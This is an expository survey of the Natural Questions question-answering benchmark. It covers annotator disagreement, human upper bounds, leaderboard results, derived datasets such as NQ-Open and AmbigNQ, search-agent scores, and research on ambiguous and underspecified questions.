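A person who takes the test is in the position of the randomly chosen annotator and would score 0.47 on average, while a system that always gives the passage would average 0.66. The system can score higher without understanding the passage any better than the person does, because it only has to predict how annotators as a group respond to such questions, and it can learn this from the training set.

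Kwiatkowski and colleagues also work out when answering starts to pay. If a share *p* of annotators would mark the passage and the rest would give a null answer, the two choices are equally good when

(1 − *p*)⁵ + 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.5

The left side is the chance that fewer than two of the five annotators mark the passage. The solution is *p* ≈ 0.314. A system should therefore answer even when it expects two-thirds of annotators to find nothing.

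This threshold maximises the share of questions handled correctly. The leaderboard ranks systems by F1, which favours answering even more. F1 equals 2*C* / (*A* + *N*), where *C* is the number of correct answers, *A* the number of answers given and *N* the number of questions that require one. One more answer adds 1 to *A* and may add 1 to *C*, so it raises F1 on average if its chance of being correct is more than half the current F1, or above 38% for a system with an F1 of 76. In the simple case above, the chance reaches 38% when about 26% of annotators would mark the passage.

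Systems attach a confidence score to each answer, and the official evaluation script finds the cut-off that gives the highest F1, as Wang and colleagues describe. The script uses the gold answers to do this, which gives systems an advantage over people. The advantage should be small, because the script adjusts only one number for thousands of questions.

### The human upper bound

Kwiatkowski and colleagues wanted to know how high a score was realistically possible, so they built a "super-annotator" from the 25 annotations per question. They set five aside as gold answers and pooled the other 20. If fewer than eight of the 20 had marked a long answer, the super-annotator's answer was null. Otherwise, it was the long answer marked most often. They also scored a single annotator against the five gold annotations.

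The table compares both with one of their two trained systems, the one that was better at finding long answers. That system used one model to choose the passage and another to pick out the short answer.

| | 2019 baseline | Single annotator | Super-annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers: precision | 52.7 | 80.4 | 90.0 |
| Long answers: recall | 57.0 | 67.6 | 84.6 |
| Long answers: F1 | 54.8 | 73.4 | 87.2 |
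| Short answers: precision | 34.3 | 63.4 | 79.1 |
| Short answers: recall | 28.9 | 52.6 | 72.6 |
| Short answers: F1 | 31.4 | 57.5 | 75.7 |

Pooling raised the human score by about 14 points on long answers and 18 on short ones, although individual annotators read no better than before. The higher score is usually called the human upper bound, which is a little misleading because no person working alone is known to reach it and a system could in principle exceed it. The cut-off of eight out of 20, or 40%, is stricter than the 31% that Kwiatkowski and colleagues derived for the simple case, so a different cut-off might have given a somewhat higher bound.

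The official score still rejects some answers that experts consider acceptable. Experts accepted 90% of single annotators' long answers, but the annotators' precision under the official rule was only 80.4%. The rule therefore rejected at least about a tenth of their long answers even though the experts accepted them. For short answers, the experts accepted 84% and precision was 63.4%, so the rule rejected at least a fifth that the experts accepted. These are rough estimates from small samples, since Kwiatkowski and colleagues collected 25 annotations each for only 302 questions. Still, they suggest that the rule reduces the effect of disagreement but does not remove it, especially for short answers.

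The choice of human score also affects comparisons with SQuAD. SQuAD's human score comes from individual crowdworkers, so the comparable Natural Questions score is the single annotator's 73.4. Researchers reported that systems had beaten humans on SQuAD but remained far behind them on Natural Questions, partly because the human score they used for Natural Questions came from the pooled judgement of 20 people.

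The 2019 baseline scored far below either human score. It did much better than untrained rules such as always choosing the first paragraph, which scored about 25 to 31 on long answers, but it had trouble deciding when to answer. Its F1 rose to 68.0 for long answers and 40.4 for short ones when it was tested only on questions that had both and didn't have to consider a null answer. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues also gave it the correct long answer, its short-answer score reached 57.7. It did much worse on lists, scoring 32.0 when the long answer was a list or list item, compared with 65.1 for paragraphs and 66.4 for tables or table rows, perhaps because only 6% of the long answers in the data are lists or list items.

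### Later systems and the leaderboard

To get an official score, teams submitted their software to an online leaderboard, and Google ran it on the hidden test questions. Google's *User FAQ* limits each team to one official attempt every seven days, to keep them from improving a system by repeatedly checking it against the test set.

The table shows the main steps in the leaderboard's history. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models. The two human rows come from the smaller 25-way sample, so differences of a point or so between a system and a person mean little.

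| System | Date | Long answer F1 | Short answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 baseline | 2019 | 55.0 | 31.5 |
| BERT baseline | January 2019 | 66.2 | 52.1 |
| RikiNet, single model | November 2019 | 74.3 | 57.9 |
| RikiNet, ensemble | November 2019 | 76.1 | 61.3 |
| ReflectionNet, ensemble | May 2020 | 77.2 | 64.1 |
| Poolingformer, ensemble | 2021 | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| *Single annotator* | | 73.4 | 57.5 |
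| *Super-annotator* | | 87.2 | 75.7 |

*A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions* (Alberti, Lee and Collins, 2019) reported the first large improvement soon afterwards. Its system cut each page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens, about 30 per question, and used BERT to look for a short answer in each. It took the highest-scoring span as its short answer, and the paragraph, table or list around that span as its long answer. About 98% of the windows contained no answer, so the researchers discarded most of these during training. The system never answered "yes" or "no" and never gave more than one span, but its short-answer score was within about five points of a single annotator's.

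Much of the progress on SQuAD did not carry over to Natural Questions. *Frustratingly Easy Natural Question Answering* (Pan, Chakravarti and colleagues, 2019) describes techniques that had produced superhuman scores on SQuAD. On Natural Questions, a very simple adaptation of BERT beat the previous best system, which had trained on four million more examples, by 1.9 points. Combining several models added another 2.3 points.

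A single model first passed the single annotator in November 2019. *RikiNet* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2020) reversed the order of the BERT baseline by choosing the long answer first and using it to find the short one. It beat the single annotator by 0.9 points on long answers and 0.4 on short ones, but these margins are too small to show a real lead given the size of the human sample. The ensemble's lead of about three to four points is more convincing.

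Wang and colleagues' ReflectionNet shows how much a system can gain by choosing better when to answer. They first trained a model to find answers, then a second model to estimate whether each answer was correct. The second model could change only the confidence in an answer, not the answer itself. On the development set, this raised a single model's F1 from 73.0 to 75.9 for long answers and from 58.2 to 61.3 for short ones. The long-answer gain moved the model from just below the single annotator's score to above it. Some of the gain may reflect better reading, since the second model also received the question and the text and had to judge whether they fitted together. But it could also have learned which kinds of answers annotators tend to mark.

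These systems overtook the single annotator on long answers by finding more of the answers that the rule required, although they were right slightly less often when they answered. Poolingformer's recall was 81.2%, against 67.6% for the annotator, and its precision was 78.5%, against 80.4%. RikiNet and ReflectionNet also had higher recall and lower precision than the annotator. This fits the calculation above, in which a system gains by answering questions that most people would leave unanswered.

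The systems could have raised their precision by answering less often, so their precision alone does not show that they read worse than a person. At a precision of 90%, ReflectionNet found 53.3% of the required long answers. At the annotator's recall of 67.6%, its precision would probably have been close to the annotator's. The super-annotator, however, found 84.6% of the required long answers at 90% precision.

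The next systems read longer stretches of the page at once. *Poolingformer* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) used windows of 4,096 tokens, eight times as long as the BERT baseline's. Its ensemble had the best long-answer score on the leaderboard but did not match ReflectionNet on short answers. Two other systems designed for long texts, BigBird-ETC and Cluster-Former, showed a similar pattern, scoring about 78 on long answers but only 57.9 and 60.9, respectively, on short ones.

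No system had beaten the super-annotator's scores when progress on the leaderboard slowed. *A Quantitative Review on Language Model Efficiency Research* (2023) still lists Poolingformer's 79.8 and ReflectionNet's 64.1 as the best test results, 7.4 and 11.6 points below the human upper bound. Google's page for the dataset describes matching human performance as a goal, and its FAQ explains how to submit a system, with no notice that the competition has closed. Neither page is dated, and it is unclear whether Google still accepts entries.

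The gap is a poor guide to what current AI systems can do. Both record holders build on RoBERTa, a 2019 improvement on BERT, and far more capable models have appeared since. But a model that reads much better would not automatically score above 87.2. It would also have to learn when annotators give a null answer, which of several suitable passages they choose, and whether they highlight "lungs" or "to the lungs".

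## The open-domain version and other datasets derived from Natural Questions

A "Natural Questions score" can come from any of several tests. In the official one, a system gets a whole Wikipedia page and may decide that the page has no answer. Other researchers have reused the questions without the page, with only the paragraph that holds the answer, or as queries for a search system. Papers often call all of these tests "NQ", but their scores are not comparable.

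### Making NQ-Open

Lee and colleagues made NQ-Open in 2019 to test a system that searches all of Wikipedia for an answer. They changed Natural Questions in three steps:

1. They kept only the questions with a short answer.
2. They removed answers of more than five tokens, because these often look like excerpts from a page and not like the usual way of giving the answer.
3. They discarded the page.

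Each example retains only a question, such as "what does the zip in zip code stand for", and one or more gold answers, in this case "Zone Improvement Plan". The metric is exact match.

The original training set has about 108,000 questions with a short answer, of which about 88,000 met the five-token limit. Google had not published the official test questions, so Lee and colleagues used the original development set for testing and set aside a random tenth of the training data for development. This gave them 79,168 training questions, 8,757 development questions and 3,610 test questions.

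NQ-Open has no required source for answers. Lee and colleagues split a copy of the English Wikipedia from 20 December 2018 into 13 million blocks of text. Other teams can use a different copy, search the live web or give the system no documents. An NQ-Open score measures only recall if the system has no documents, and search and reading together otherwise.

Every question in NQ-Open has a gold answer, so a system loses nothing by guessing, and the test cannot measure whether a system declines to answer when it should. NQ-Open also omits questions that need an explanation, such as the one about Queen Elizabeth's signature, because they have only a long answer.

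Without long answers, nothing in the dataset shows which passage supports a gold answer. Developers training a search system often look for passages that contain the answer's words, but such passages can fail to answer the question. Lee and colleagues give the example "How many districts are in the state of Alabama?", with the gold answer "seven". A passage about Alabama's seven congressional districts answers the question, but one that lists Alabama among seven states with a certain tax on food contains the same word without answering it. The problem remains in current work. *SEEDS* (2026) describes a system that learns which documents to open, and for Natural Questions it counts any document that contains a gold answer as a good choice.

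NQ-Open also lost most of the information from the five annotators. It lists their answers to each test question regardless of how many of them found no answer. If one annotator gives a short answer and the other four give none, the official rule requires a null answer, while NQ-Open requires the one annotator's answer.

### A harder test set

The conversion made the test set harder than the other two sets. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) explain why in *AmbigQA*, having found the problem while reusing NQ-Open questions for AmbigNQ, a dataset of ambiguous questions.

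A question enters NQ-Open if at least one annotator gave it a short answer. Training and development questions each had one annotator, while test questions had five. If a share *p* of annotators would give a question a short answer, the question has probability *p* of entering the development set and 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ of entering the test set.

| Annotators who would give a short answer | Chance of entering the development set | Chance of entering the test set |
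|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 90% | 90% | almost 100% |

A question that only a fifth of annotators would answer is more than three times as likely to enter the test set as the development set, while an easy question is about equally likely to enter either. Some of the hard questions this adds to the test set are hard only because their gold answers are doubtful. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' expert check, most questions that divided the annotators had debatable answers.

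In the finished test set, 34.6% of the individual annotations are null. For 33.9% of the questions, most annotators gave no short answer.

The difference does not show in the usual scores because test questions also have more gold answers (1.8 on average, against 1.2 in the development set), and a system has to match only one. Min and colleagues scored four systems on both sets. Their own system scored 42.0% on the development set and 42.2% on the test set. When they counted only the first gold answer to each question, it scored 38.8% and 31.1%, and the other three systems also scored five to seven points lower on the test set than on the development set.

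The harder questions lower the test score by about as much as the additional gold answers raise it, so the two sets only look equally difficult. With one gold answer per question, the same four systems would score about 9 to 12 points lower on the test set.

### Versions that supply the passage

In *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) converted 18 datasets to a single format for a competition in which teams trained a system on some datasets and tested it on others. They kept the Natural Questions examples that had short answers and supplied the long answer as the passage. Their version has 104,071 training questions and 12,836 development questions. The competition used it only for training.

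This task is much easier than the original because the system does not have to find the right part of the page or decide whether to answer. Giving similar help to Kwiatkowski and colleagues' 2019 baseline almost doubled its short-answer score.

The scoring is also more lenient. The official score compares positions on the page, so a system must select the same words in the same place as an annotator did. Fisch and colleagues compare only the text of the answers, using exact match and token F1, and accept the right words from anywhere in the passage.

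In this form, Natural Questions closely resembles SQuAD. Both supply one short passage that contains the answer. These passages average 153 tokens in Natural Questions and 137 in SQuAD. The main remaining difference is that the people who asked Google had not seen the passage. Comparing SQuAD with this version is a better way to measure the effect of that difference than comparing it with the official test.

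BoolQ also supplies a passage, but the system answers only "yes" or "no". Clark, Lee and colleagues put about 9,400 questions in the training set and 3,200 each in the development and test sets. All the questions they took from Natural Questions are in the training set, so the test set contains only newly collected ones.

About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a system can score that much by always answering "yes". The best system that Clark, Lee and colleagues trained on BoolQ alone scored only 69.6%. Their best system overall, which they trained on the natural language inference dataset MultiNLI before BoolQ, scored 80.4%. By comparison, the annotators were right on 90% of the 110 questions that three of the researchers checked.

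A system cannot copy the answer to a yes/no question from the passage. For 38.7% of the questions that the researchers analysed, the passage directly confirms or denies the point in question, usually in different words. The rest require some inference. For example, one question is "Did Bonnie Blair's daughter make the Olympic team?", and the passage mentions only that the daughter competed in the 2018 US Olympic speed skating trials. The answer is "no", because a passage about her skating would have mentioned it if she had qualified.

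### Versions that test search

*BEIR* (2021) presents a collection of datasets for testing search systems, and uses questions from Natural Questions as queries. For each of 3,452 questions, a system ranks 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages but does not have to answer the question. The collection leaves out questions that have no answer, a table as the answer or conflicting Wikipedia pages. Unlike NQ-Open, it includes questions that need a longer passage as their answer.

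The metric, nDCG@10, is higher the closer a relevant passage is to the top of the first ten results. If a question has one relevant passage, a system scores 1 for ranking it first, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third, and 0 if it isn't in the top ten. The word-matching formula BM25 averaged 0.329. The best system in the original comparison used a neural network to reorder BM25's top 100 results and averaged 0.533.

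Each question has only 1.2 relevant passages on average, because the annotators looked at a single page. If another page states the same fact, a system that ranks it first gets no credit. In *KILT*, Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020) showed crowdworkers passages that search systems had found for Natural Questions and asked which contained enough evidence for the answer. The average number of supporting pages per question rose from 1 to 1.57. The crowdworkers often disagreed, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that search scores on Natural Questions are too low.

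Petroni and colleagues also made their own open-domain version. It uses a copy of Wikipedia from 1 August 2019, and its test questions come from a part of Natural Questions that Google had never published. One of its scores credits an answer only if the system also finds a page that supports it, so a lucky guess is less likely to count than on NQ-Open.

The table compares these versions with the original.

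| Version | What the system gets | What it returns | Abilities tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | question and whole Wikipedia page | long answer, short answer or null answer | finding (within the page), reading, abstaining |
| NQ-Open, open-book | question and a collection of documents | short answer | finding, reading, some recalling |
| NQ-Open, closed-book | question | short answer | recalling |
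| KILT | question and 5.9 million Wikipedia articles | short answer and supporting pages | finding, reading, some recalling |
| MRQA | question and long answer | short answer | reading |
| BoolQ | question and passage | yes or no | reading |
| BEIR | question and 2.7 million passages | ranked list of passages | finding |

Only the original tests whether a system knows when to abstain.

### Search agents and current scores

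Researchers now also use NQ-Open to train search agents, which are language models that write their own queries, read the results and search again if necessary. The method in *Search-R1* (2025), which many later projects have copied, trains a model on questions from NQ-Open and HotpotQA. The model reasons about a question and writes a query, and a search program returns three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The model can then search again or answer, with a limit of four actions. It receives a reward of 1 if its answer exactly matches a gold answer and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning makes the behaviour that led to rewards more likely.

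Later projects have kept much of this design. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) uses the same 169,615 training questions, and *GrepSeek* (2026) uses the 2018 copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages. The old copy suits the test because the gold answers date from the same period. An agent that searches the live web may find the date of a newer television season and be marked wrong.

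That complicates comparisons between agents. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) compares an agent that searches the 2018 Wikipedia with two that use Google Search. The old copy is probably an advantage on questions whose answers have changed, although the paper treats it as a disadvantage.

In *A2Search*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) found several defensible answers for 19.3% of the Natural Questions examples they sampled, then trained an agent that can give more than one answer. They score it with an F1 that counts whole answers, which rewards covering the gold answers and penalizes adding wrong ones. Their test has 8,757 questions, which matches the size of the NQ-Open development set, not the test set.

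The table shows scores from these projects and from two others that train similar agents, *SOAR* (2026) and *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026). "7B" means the model has seven billion parameters. All the documents come from the 2018 version of Wikipedia.

| Source | System | Documents | NQ-Open set | Metric | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
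| *Search-R1* | 7B model, no extra training | no | test | exact match | 13.4 |
| *Search-R1* | 7B model, trained without search | no | test | exact match | 27.0 |
| *Search-R1* | 7B model, one search | yes | test | exact match | 34.9 |
| *Search-R1* | 7B search agent | yes | test | exact match | 48.0 |
| Zhang, Niu and colleagues | 7B model, no extra training | no | development | whole-answer F1 | 14.3 |
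| Zhang, Niu and colleagues | 7B Search-R1 agent | yes | development | whole-answer F1 | 47.7 |
| Zhang, Niu and colleagues | 7B agent, several answers allowed | yes | development | whole-answer F1 | 51.4 |
| *Dense Process Supervision* | 7B search agent | yes | test | exact match | 46.3 |
| *SOAR* | search agent | yes | test | exact match | 46.4 |
| *Grounded Credit Assignment* | 3B Search-R1 agent | yes | test | exact match | 47.2 |

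Access to documents raises scores a lot, but so does training on the dataset. Training without search doubled the 7B model's score from 13.4 to 27.0. The model may have become better at recalling facts, learned to give the short answers that exact match rewards, or seen training questions that recur in the test set. A trained agent can benefit in the same ways, so its lead over an untrained model is not purely a gain in searching or reading.

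The starting model also affects the score. The agent that scored 48.0 started from the base version of the model, which has had no training in following instructions. Agents that started from the instruction-trained version, which the first three systems in the table also used, scored 39.3 or 42.9, depending on the learning algorithm.

Even the same method can score very differently between papers. For a 3B agent that started from the instruction-trained model, *Search-R1* reports 34.1 with one learning algorithm and 39.7 with another. *Grounded Credit Assignment* reports 47.2 for the same model trained with the second algorithm. Chance alone probably does not explain this 7.5-point gap, since the scores in *SOAR* had a standard deviation of only about half a point over four runs.

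A new method can therefore look better just because it is compared with a weak baseline. The 3B agent in *Dense Process Supervision* scored 43.9, above the 34.1 that the paper lists for Search-R1 but below the later figure of 47.2.

Similar scores can measure different things. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) reports 47.98 for a system that answers from retrieved passages, almost the same as the score of the best 7B Search-R1 agent. But the 47.98 is token F1, which gives partial credit, so the system's exact match score would normally be lower.

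Some reported scores come from only part of the test set. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) uses a random 1,000 of the test questions to save computing time. For a system that scores around 47%, the margin of error is about three points either way on 1,000 questions, compared with about 1.6 on all 3,610. Many of the differences between recent agents' scores are smaller than three points.

Exact-match scores on the NQ-Open test set have risen slowly, from 33.3% for Lee and colleagues' system in 2019 to 42.2% for Min and colleagues' in 2020 and between 46% and 49% for most of these agents. One reason may be that the gold answers vary so much. Min and colleagues found that two annotators' answers to the same test question matched only 49.2% of the time. Systems can score above that rate because they may match any of the gold answers, but even a very good reader needs some luck with the wording. The agents also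 use fairly small models, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest current systems could achieve.

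## Ambiguous and underspecified questions

NQ-Open includes the question "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" According to the Wikipedia article on the film, it premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas in Britain and the United States on 16 November, so either date could be the answer. If the dataset records only one of them, a system that answers with the other date gets zero on exact match, even though the article supports its answer.

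Before seeing the Wikipedia page, Natural Questions annotators rejected questions that looked ambiguous, so most of the remaining ambiguity in NQ-Open is noticeable only after some reading.

An ambiguous question has two or more readings that lead to different answers. An underspecified question leaves out information needed to determine a single answer, such as the date it was asked. Many questions are both, and researchers define the categories differently. This is partly why their estimates of the share of Natural Questions affected range from about a sixth to more than half.

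### Building AmbigNQ

The highest estimate comes from Min and colleagues, who tried to find every plausible answer to each of 14,042 questions from NQ-Open. They called the resulting dataset AmbigNQ, though later papers often call it AmbigQA, after the task it was made for. The original annotators saw only one page per question, chosen by Google's search, while the AmbigNQ workers could search all of English Wikipedia. They usually wrote several queries and opened several pages for each question.

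A worker who found more than one answer also wrote a separate version of the question for each answer, changing as few words as possible. One version of the Harry Potter question asks about the Odeon Leicester Square, where the premiere took place, and the other asks about cinemas in general. Two workers did this separately for each development and test question. A third worker, the validator, checked both lists and could reject answers or combine the lists. The researchers skipped this check when the two lists matched exactly, which happened for 37% of the questions. Each training question had one worker and no validator.

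The first two workers often found different answers. Min and colleagues scored one worker's list against the other's and got an F1 of 60.8, counting whole answers. At the checking stage, the researchers' own judgements on 50 questions matched the validators' much more closely, with an F1 of 89.0. People apparently recognise a valid answer when they see it but often fail to find it on their own, so AmbigNQ probably still lacks some valid answers, especially in the training set.

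The table shows how many answers the workers found.

| Set | Questions | One answer | Two | Three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10,036 | 53% | 24% | 14% | 10% |
| Development | 2,002 | 49% | 23% | 14% | 13% |
| Test | 2,004 | 44% | 24% | 16% | 16% |

More than half of the development and test questions had several answers. Such questions were most common in the test set, probably because the way NQ-Open was built gave it many questions that the original annotators disagreed on.

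Min and colleagues also attribute much of the disagreement between annotators in NQ-Open to ambiguity. Two annotators' answers match only 49.2% of the time, but that figure comes from comparing strings, so "lungs" and "to the lungs" count as a disagreement.

The researchers sorted 100 development examples into six types of ambiguity. Some examples belong to more than one type, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

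| Type | Share | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which event | 39% | What season does meredith and derek get married in grey's anatomy? | Season 5 (informally), season 7 (legally) |
| Which property | 27% | How many episode in seven deadly sins season 2? | 25, or 26 with a bonus episode |
| Which person or thing | 23% | How many sacks does clay matthews have in his career? | 69.5 (the father), 91.5 (the son) |
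| What type of answer | 16% | Who sings the song what a beautiful name it is? | Hillsong Live (the group), Brooke Ligertwood (its lead singer) |
| Which time | 13% | When does the new family guy season come out? | Different dates for seasons 14, 15 and 16 |
| Several questions in one | 3% | Who was british pm and viceroy during quit india movement? | Winston Churchill, Victor Hope |

Some of these types do more harm than others. The question about Clay Matthews can mislead, because a reader cannot tell which of two American football players the user meant. The question about the Quit India movement is clear and has two names as its answer.

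The task also treats all of a question's answers as equally plausible, though often they are not. "Sorcerer's Stone" is the American title of the Harry Potter film, so the person who typed that query was probably American and wanted to know when the film reached cinemas, not when it premiered in London. Counting possible answers therefore overstates how often a sensible reader would be unsure which answer was wanted.

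### Answers that depend on the date or place

When a user typed "When does the new family guy season come out?", "new" referred to one particular season. The question became underspecified when it entered NQ-Open, because the dataset doesn't record when the user asked it.

Min and colleagues told their workers to answer questions whose answers change over time by listing up to three of the most recent events before 1 January 2018. For *Family Guy*, an American cartoon, the workers listed the start dates of seasons 16, 15 and 14, in 2017, 2016 and 2015. But most NQ-Open systems search a copy of Wikipedia from 20 December 2018, and another season had started by then. If a system correctly gives the start date of the newest season in that copy, its answer is not on the workers' list.

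*SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) studies questions whose answers depend on when or where somebody asks them, and estimates that they make up about 16.5% of NQ-Open. The legal drinking age, for example, depends on the country. Zhang and Choi then collected the answers for other dates and places. Systems trained on older data scored roughly 15 points lower on questions about the present, even when they could search an updated copy of Wikipedia, perhaps because they had learned the old answers during training.

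A later study found a similar share using a different method. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) inspected 2,000 AmbigNQ questions by hand while building QuireQA, a test of whether systems can detect ambiguity. They dropped 321 (16%) because the answers change over time. They also corrected wrong or outdated answers to 73 of the 1,679 questions they kept.

One question they kept asks which country is the most populous. They list India as the answer and flag the question for rechecking. India overtook China in 2023, so a system that searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia will answer "China".

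The age of the documents can therefore raise or lower a score. If the gold answer is outdated, a system with old documents gains a point for giving it. Newer language models, which learned from newer text, can score lower on such questions because their knowledge is more current.

### Whether more than half of the questions are ambiguous

Lee, Park and colleagues object to treating every question with several answers as ambiguous. They compare "What is the capital of Georgia?" with "Where is the Colosseum?" The first can be answered with Tbilisi or Atlanta, but only one of them can be what the user wants. The second can be answered with Rome, Italy or Europe, which are all correct.

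In their definition, a question is ambiguous only if it has two valid answers that cannot both be true under a single reading. They turned this into three rules for treating several answers as one:

- **Lists.** The answers are parts of one complete response, such as the places where a crew shot a film.
- **Granularity.** The answers describe the same thing more or less precisely, such as the mountain, the state and the country where the oldest bristlecone pine grows.
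- **Aspects.** The answers are sides of the same thing, such as a band and its singer.

These rules exclude much of what Min and colleagues counted as ambiguous. The rule about aspects covers cases like Hillsong Live and Brooke Ligertwood, and the rule about lists probably covers most questions that ask for two things. Lee, Park and colleagues had also removed most time-dependent questions.

Among the 1,679 questions they kept, the researchers changed 206 labels from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 the other way, leaving 414 ambiguous questions, or 25%. AmbigNQ must therefore have labelled 605 of the 1,679 as ambiguous (414 + 206 − 15), or 36%. Under the new definition, about a third of those 605 labels changed. The 25% figure is less certain than the number of changed labels, because the researchers also tried to balance the types of question when they drew the sample.

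Their rules still leave a lot to judgement. Two answers belong together if one response can contain both without making either incorrect, irrelevant or misleading. But a response can contain almost any two answers if it explains them, as in "Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia the country, and Atlanta is the capital of Georgia the state". QuireQA treats "When did *The Simpsons* first air?" as ambiguous because the family appeared in short films in 1987 and in its own programme in 1989. A single sentence could give both dates, just as it could name a band and its singer.

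Two of the researchers labelled 150 questions separately and agreed on 88% of them. A third of the questions were visibly defective, such as "what is the", and easy to classify, so agreement on the difficult cases may have been lower.

Narrowing the definition of ambiguity also does not make scores fairer. If the gold answer names the mountain where the pine grows, a system that names the state scores zero on exact match, whether or not the question counts as ambiguous.

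Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, found a different problem with AmbigNQ, which is that some of its rewritten questions are faulty. They built AmbigQA-HQ, a set of 100 ambiguous questions, by choosing 96 from AmbigNQ, correcting them by hand and adding four of their own. They describe several kinds of error:

| Error | Original question | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
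| A rewrite changes the question | Who landed the first quad jump in figure skating? | One version asks for the first woman |
| A rewrite is still ambiguous | Who is the girl in ZZ Top's "Legs" video? | One version has three women as its answer |
| A rewrite adds an unsupported reading | When did "The Haves and the Have Nots" start? | One version asks about individual episodes |
| Several rewrites have the same answer | Who made the song "Total Eclipse of the Heart"? | Six versions share two answers |
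| The answer is wrong | When was the first "Texas Chainsaw Massacre" movie made? | The date of filming is a year too late |

They also reject some of AmbigNQ's questions about time. In their view, "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" has one answer, and the versions about 2014, 2016 and 2017 are different questions. This is reasonable if the reader knows when the user asked. If a dataset leaves out the date, the question lacks information needed to answer it, but it still has only one reading.

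Tang and colleagues' results suggest that errors in AmbigNQ affect scores, though they do not report how many of its questions contain errors, and they chose their own 100 questions for quality. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to list every plausible answer to each question, then compared its list with the reference answers it could reliably give when asked the clear version of the question. GPT-5.5 scored an F1 of 68.5 on the corrected set and 46.9 on 1,000 ambiguous questions from the original dataset. The researchers think that errors in the original explain much of the difference, but the two sets contain different questions, so the corrected set may also be easier.

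Zhang, Niu and colleagues looked for alternative answers without human annotators, in order to train their A²Search agent. They took 49,938 training questions from three datasets, 15,000 of them from Natural Questions, and proceeded in four steps:

1. Five search agents each tried every question 16 times, using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. This produced about four million attempts.
2. A language model removed answers that meant the same as the gold answer. The researchers also discarded all of an agent's attempts at a question if it never found the gold answer, since the question might simply have been too hard for it.
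3. Four other language models judged whether the documents in each remaining attempt supported its answer. An answer survived if at least three of them thought so.
4. One of these four models then grouped answers that differed only in wording.

The researchers found alternative answers for 19.0% of all questions. The share was 19.3% (2,899 questions) for Natural Questions, compared with 27.6% for MuSiQue and 7.2% for 2Wiki, two datasets whose questions require several facts. When people checked 100 of the accepted answers, they agreed with 96.

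This method misses some ambiguity. An alternative counts only if one of the agents finds it, and the second step throws out questions on which all the agents preferred a reading other than the annotator's. The method also counts separately some answers that Lee, Park and colleagues would combine. For example, it lists both Constantinople and a palace in Constantinople for a question about where an Ottoman sultan died.

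The table compares the estimates that come from Natural Questions.

| Source | What counts | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | people found several plausible answers | AmbigNQ test set | 56% |
| Min and colleagues | people found several plausible answers | AmbigNQ development set | 51% |
| Lee, Park and colleagues | valid answers conflict | 1,679 AmbigNQ questions with stable answers | 25% |
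| Zhang, Niu and colleagues | agents found another supported answer | 15,000 training questions | 19% |
| *SituatedQA* | the answer depends on time or place | NQ-Open | 16.5% |

A persistent searcher can therefore find a second answer to more than half of the questions, but fewer of them leave a reader in real doubt. A better estimate for those is a quarter, plus some of the questions whose answers change over time.

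### How many points ambiguity costs

Ambiguity mostly lowers scores, because a system can choose a valid reading that nobody recorded. A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a system knows every plausible answer to each question in the AmbigNQ test set and picks one at random, while the dataset records only one of them as gold. Using the shares above, and counting "four or more" as four, the system would score

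0.44 + 0.24 × 1/2 + 0.16 × 1/3 + 0.16 × 1/4 ≈ 0.65

A system with perfect knowledge should lose much less than the estimated loss of about 35 points, because one reading is usually more popular than the others and a system can learn from the training data which readings annotators tend to choose. The NQ-Open test set also lists an average of 1.8 gold answers per question, although some differ only in wording.

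The loss may also be greater for models that know more. Tang and colleagues found that larger models tend to know more of the valid answers to AmbigNQ's questions. They use the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", for which the answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. If the gold answer is Holloway, a model that knows only the older film will get the point, while one that knows both may choose Johansson and lose it.

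In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) tried to measure directly how much underspecified questions lower scores. They sorted questions into clear and underspecified ones, rewrote the underspecified ones, and checked whether two language models then gave better answers.

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, classified each question as fully specified or underspecified from the question alone. It was chosen from ten models after a test on 855 labelled questions, about half of them underspecified. It was right 71% of the time, slightly more often than the larger models in the same family. On a smaller set of 150 questions checked by a linguistics expert, it was right 77% of the time.

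They then applied it to 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and to all 824 questions in FRAMES, a newer dataset of difficult multi-step questions. It flagged 15.9% of the questions in TriviaQA and 53.4% of those in FRAMES, with Natural Questions in between. In the version published in July 2026, Huang and colleagues reported a highest rate of over 60%.

These shares are rough because the classifier may have flagged clear questions. If it wrongly flagged 23% of them, it would report a share of 23% even for a dataset with no underspecified questions. Its error rate on quiz questions must be lower, since it flagged only 15.9% of TriviaQA, but its rate on Google queries could be different. Some of its reasoning was also poor. Its decision to flag a TriviaQA question about "The Wedding March" was based partly on the false claim that "Here Comes the Bride" came from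 a 1935 film of *The Wizard of Oz*.

The classifier is also based on a different definition of the problem from the other studies. The Harry Potter question looks clear on its own, so a model that sees only the question may well judge it fully specified. But Huang and colleagues count a question as underspecified if it leaves the level of detail open, which Lee, Park and colleagues decided not to count. Huang and colleagues left AmbigNQ out of the 855 questions they used to choose the classifier, partly because its workers had searched for every possible answer and so drew much finer distinctions.

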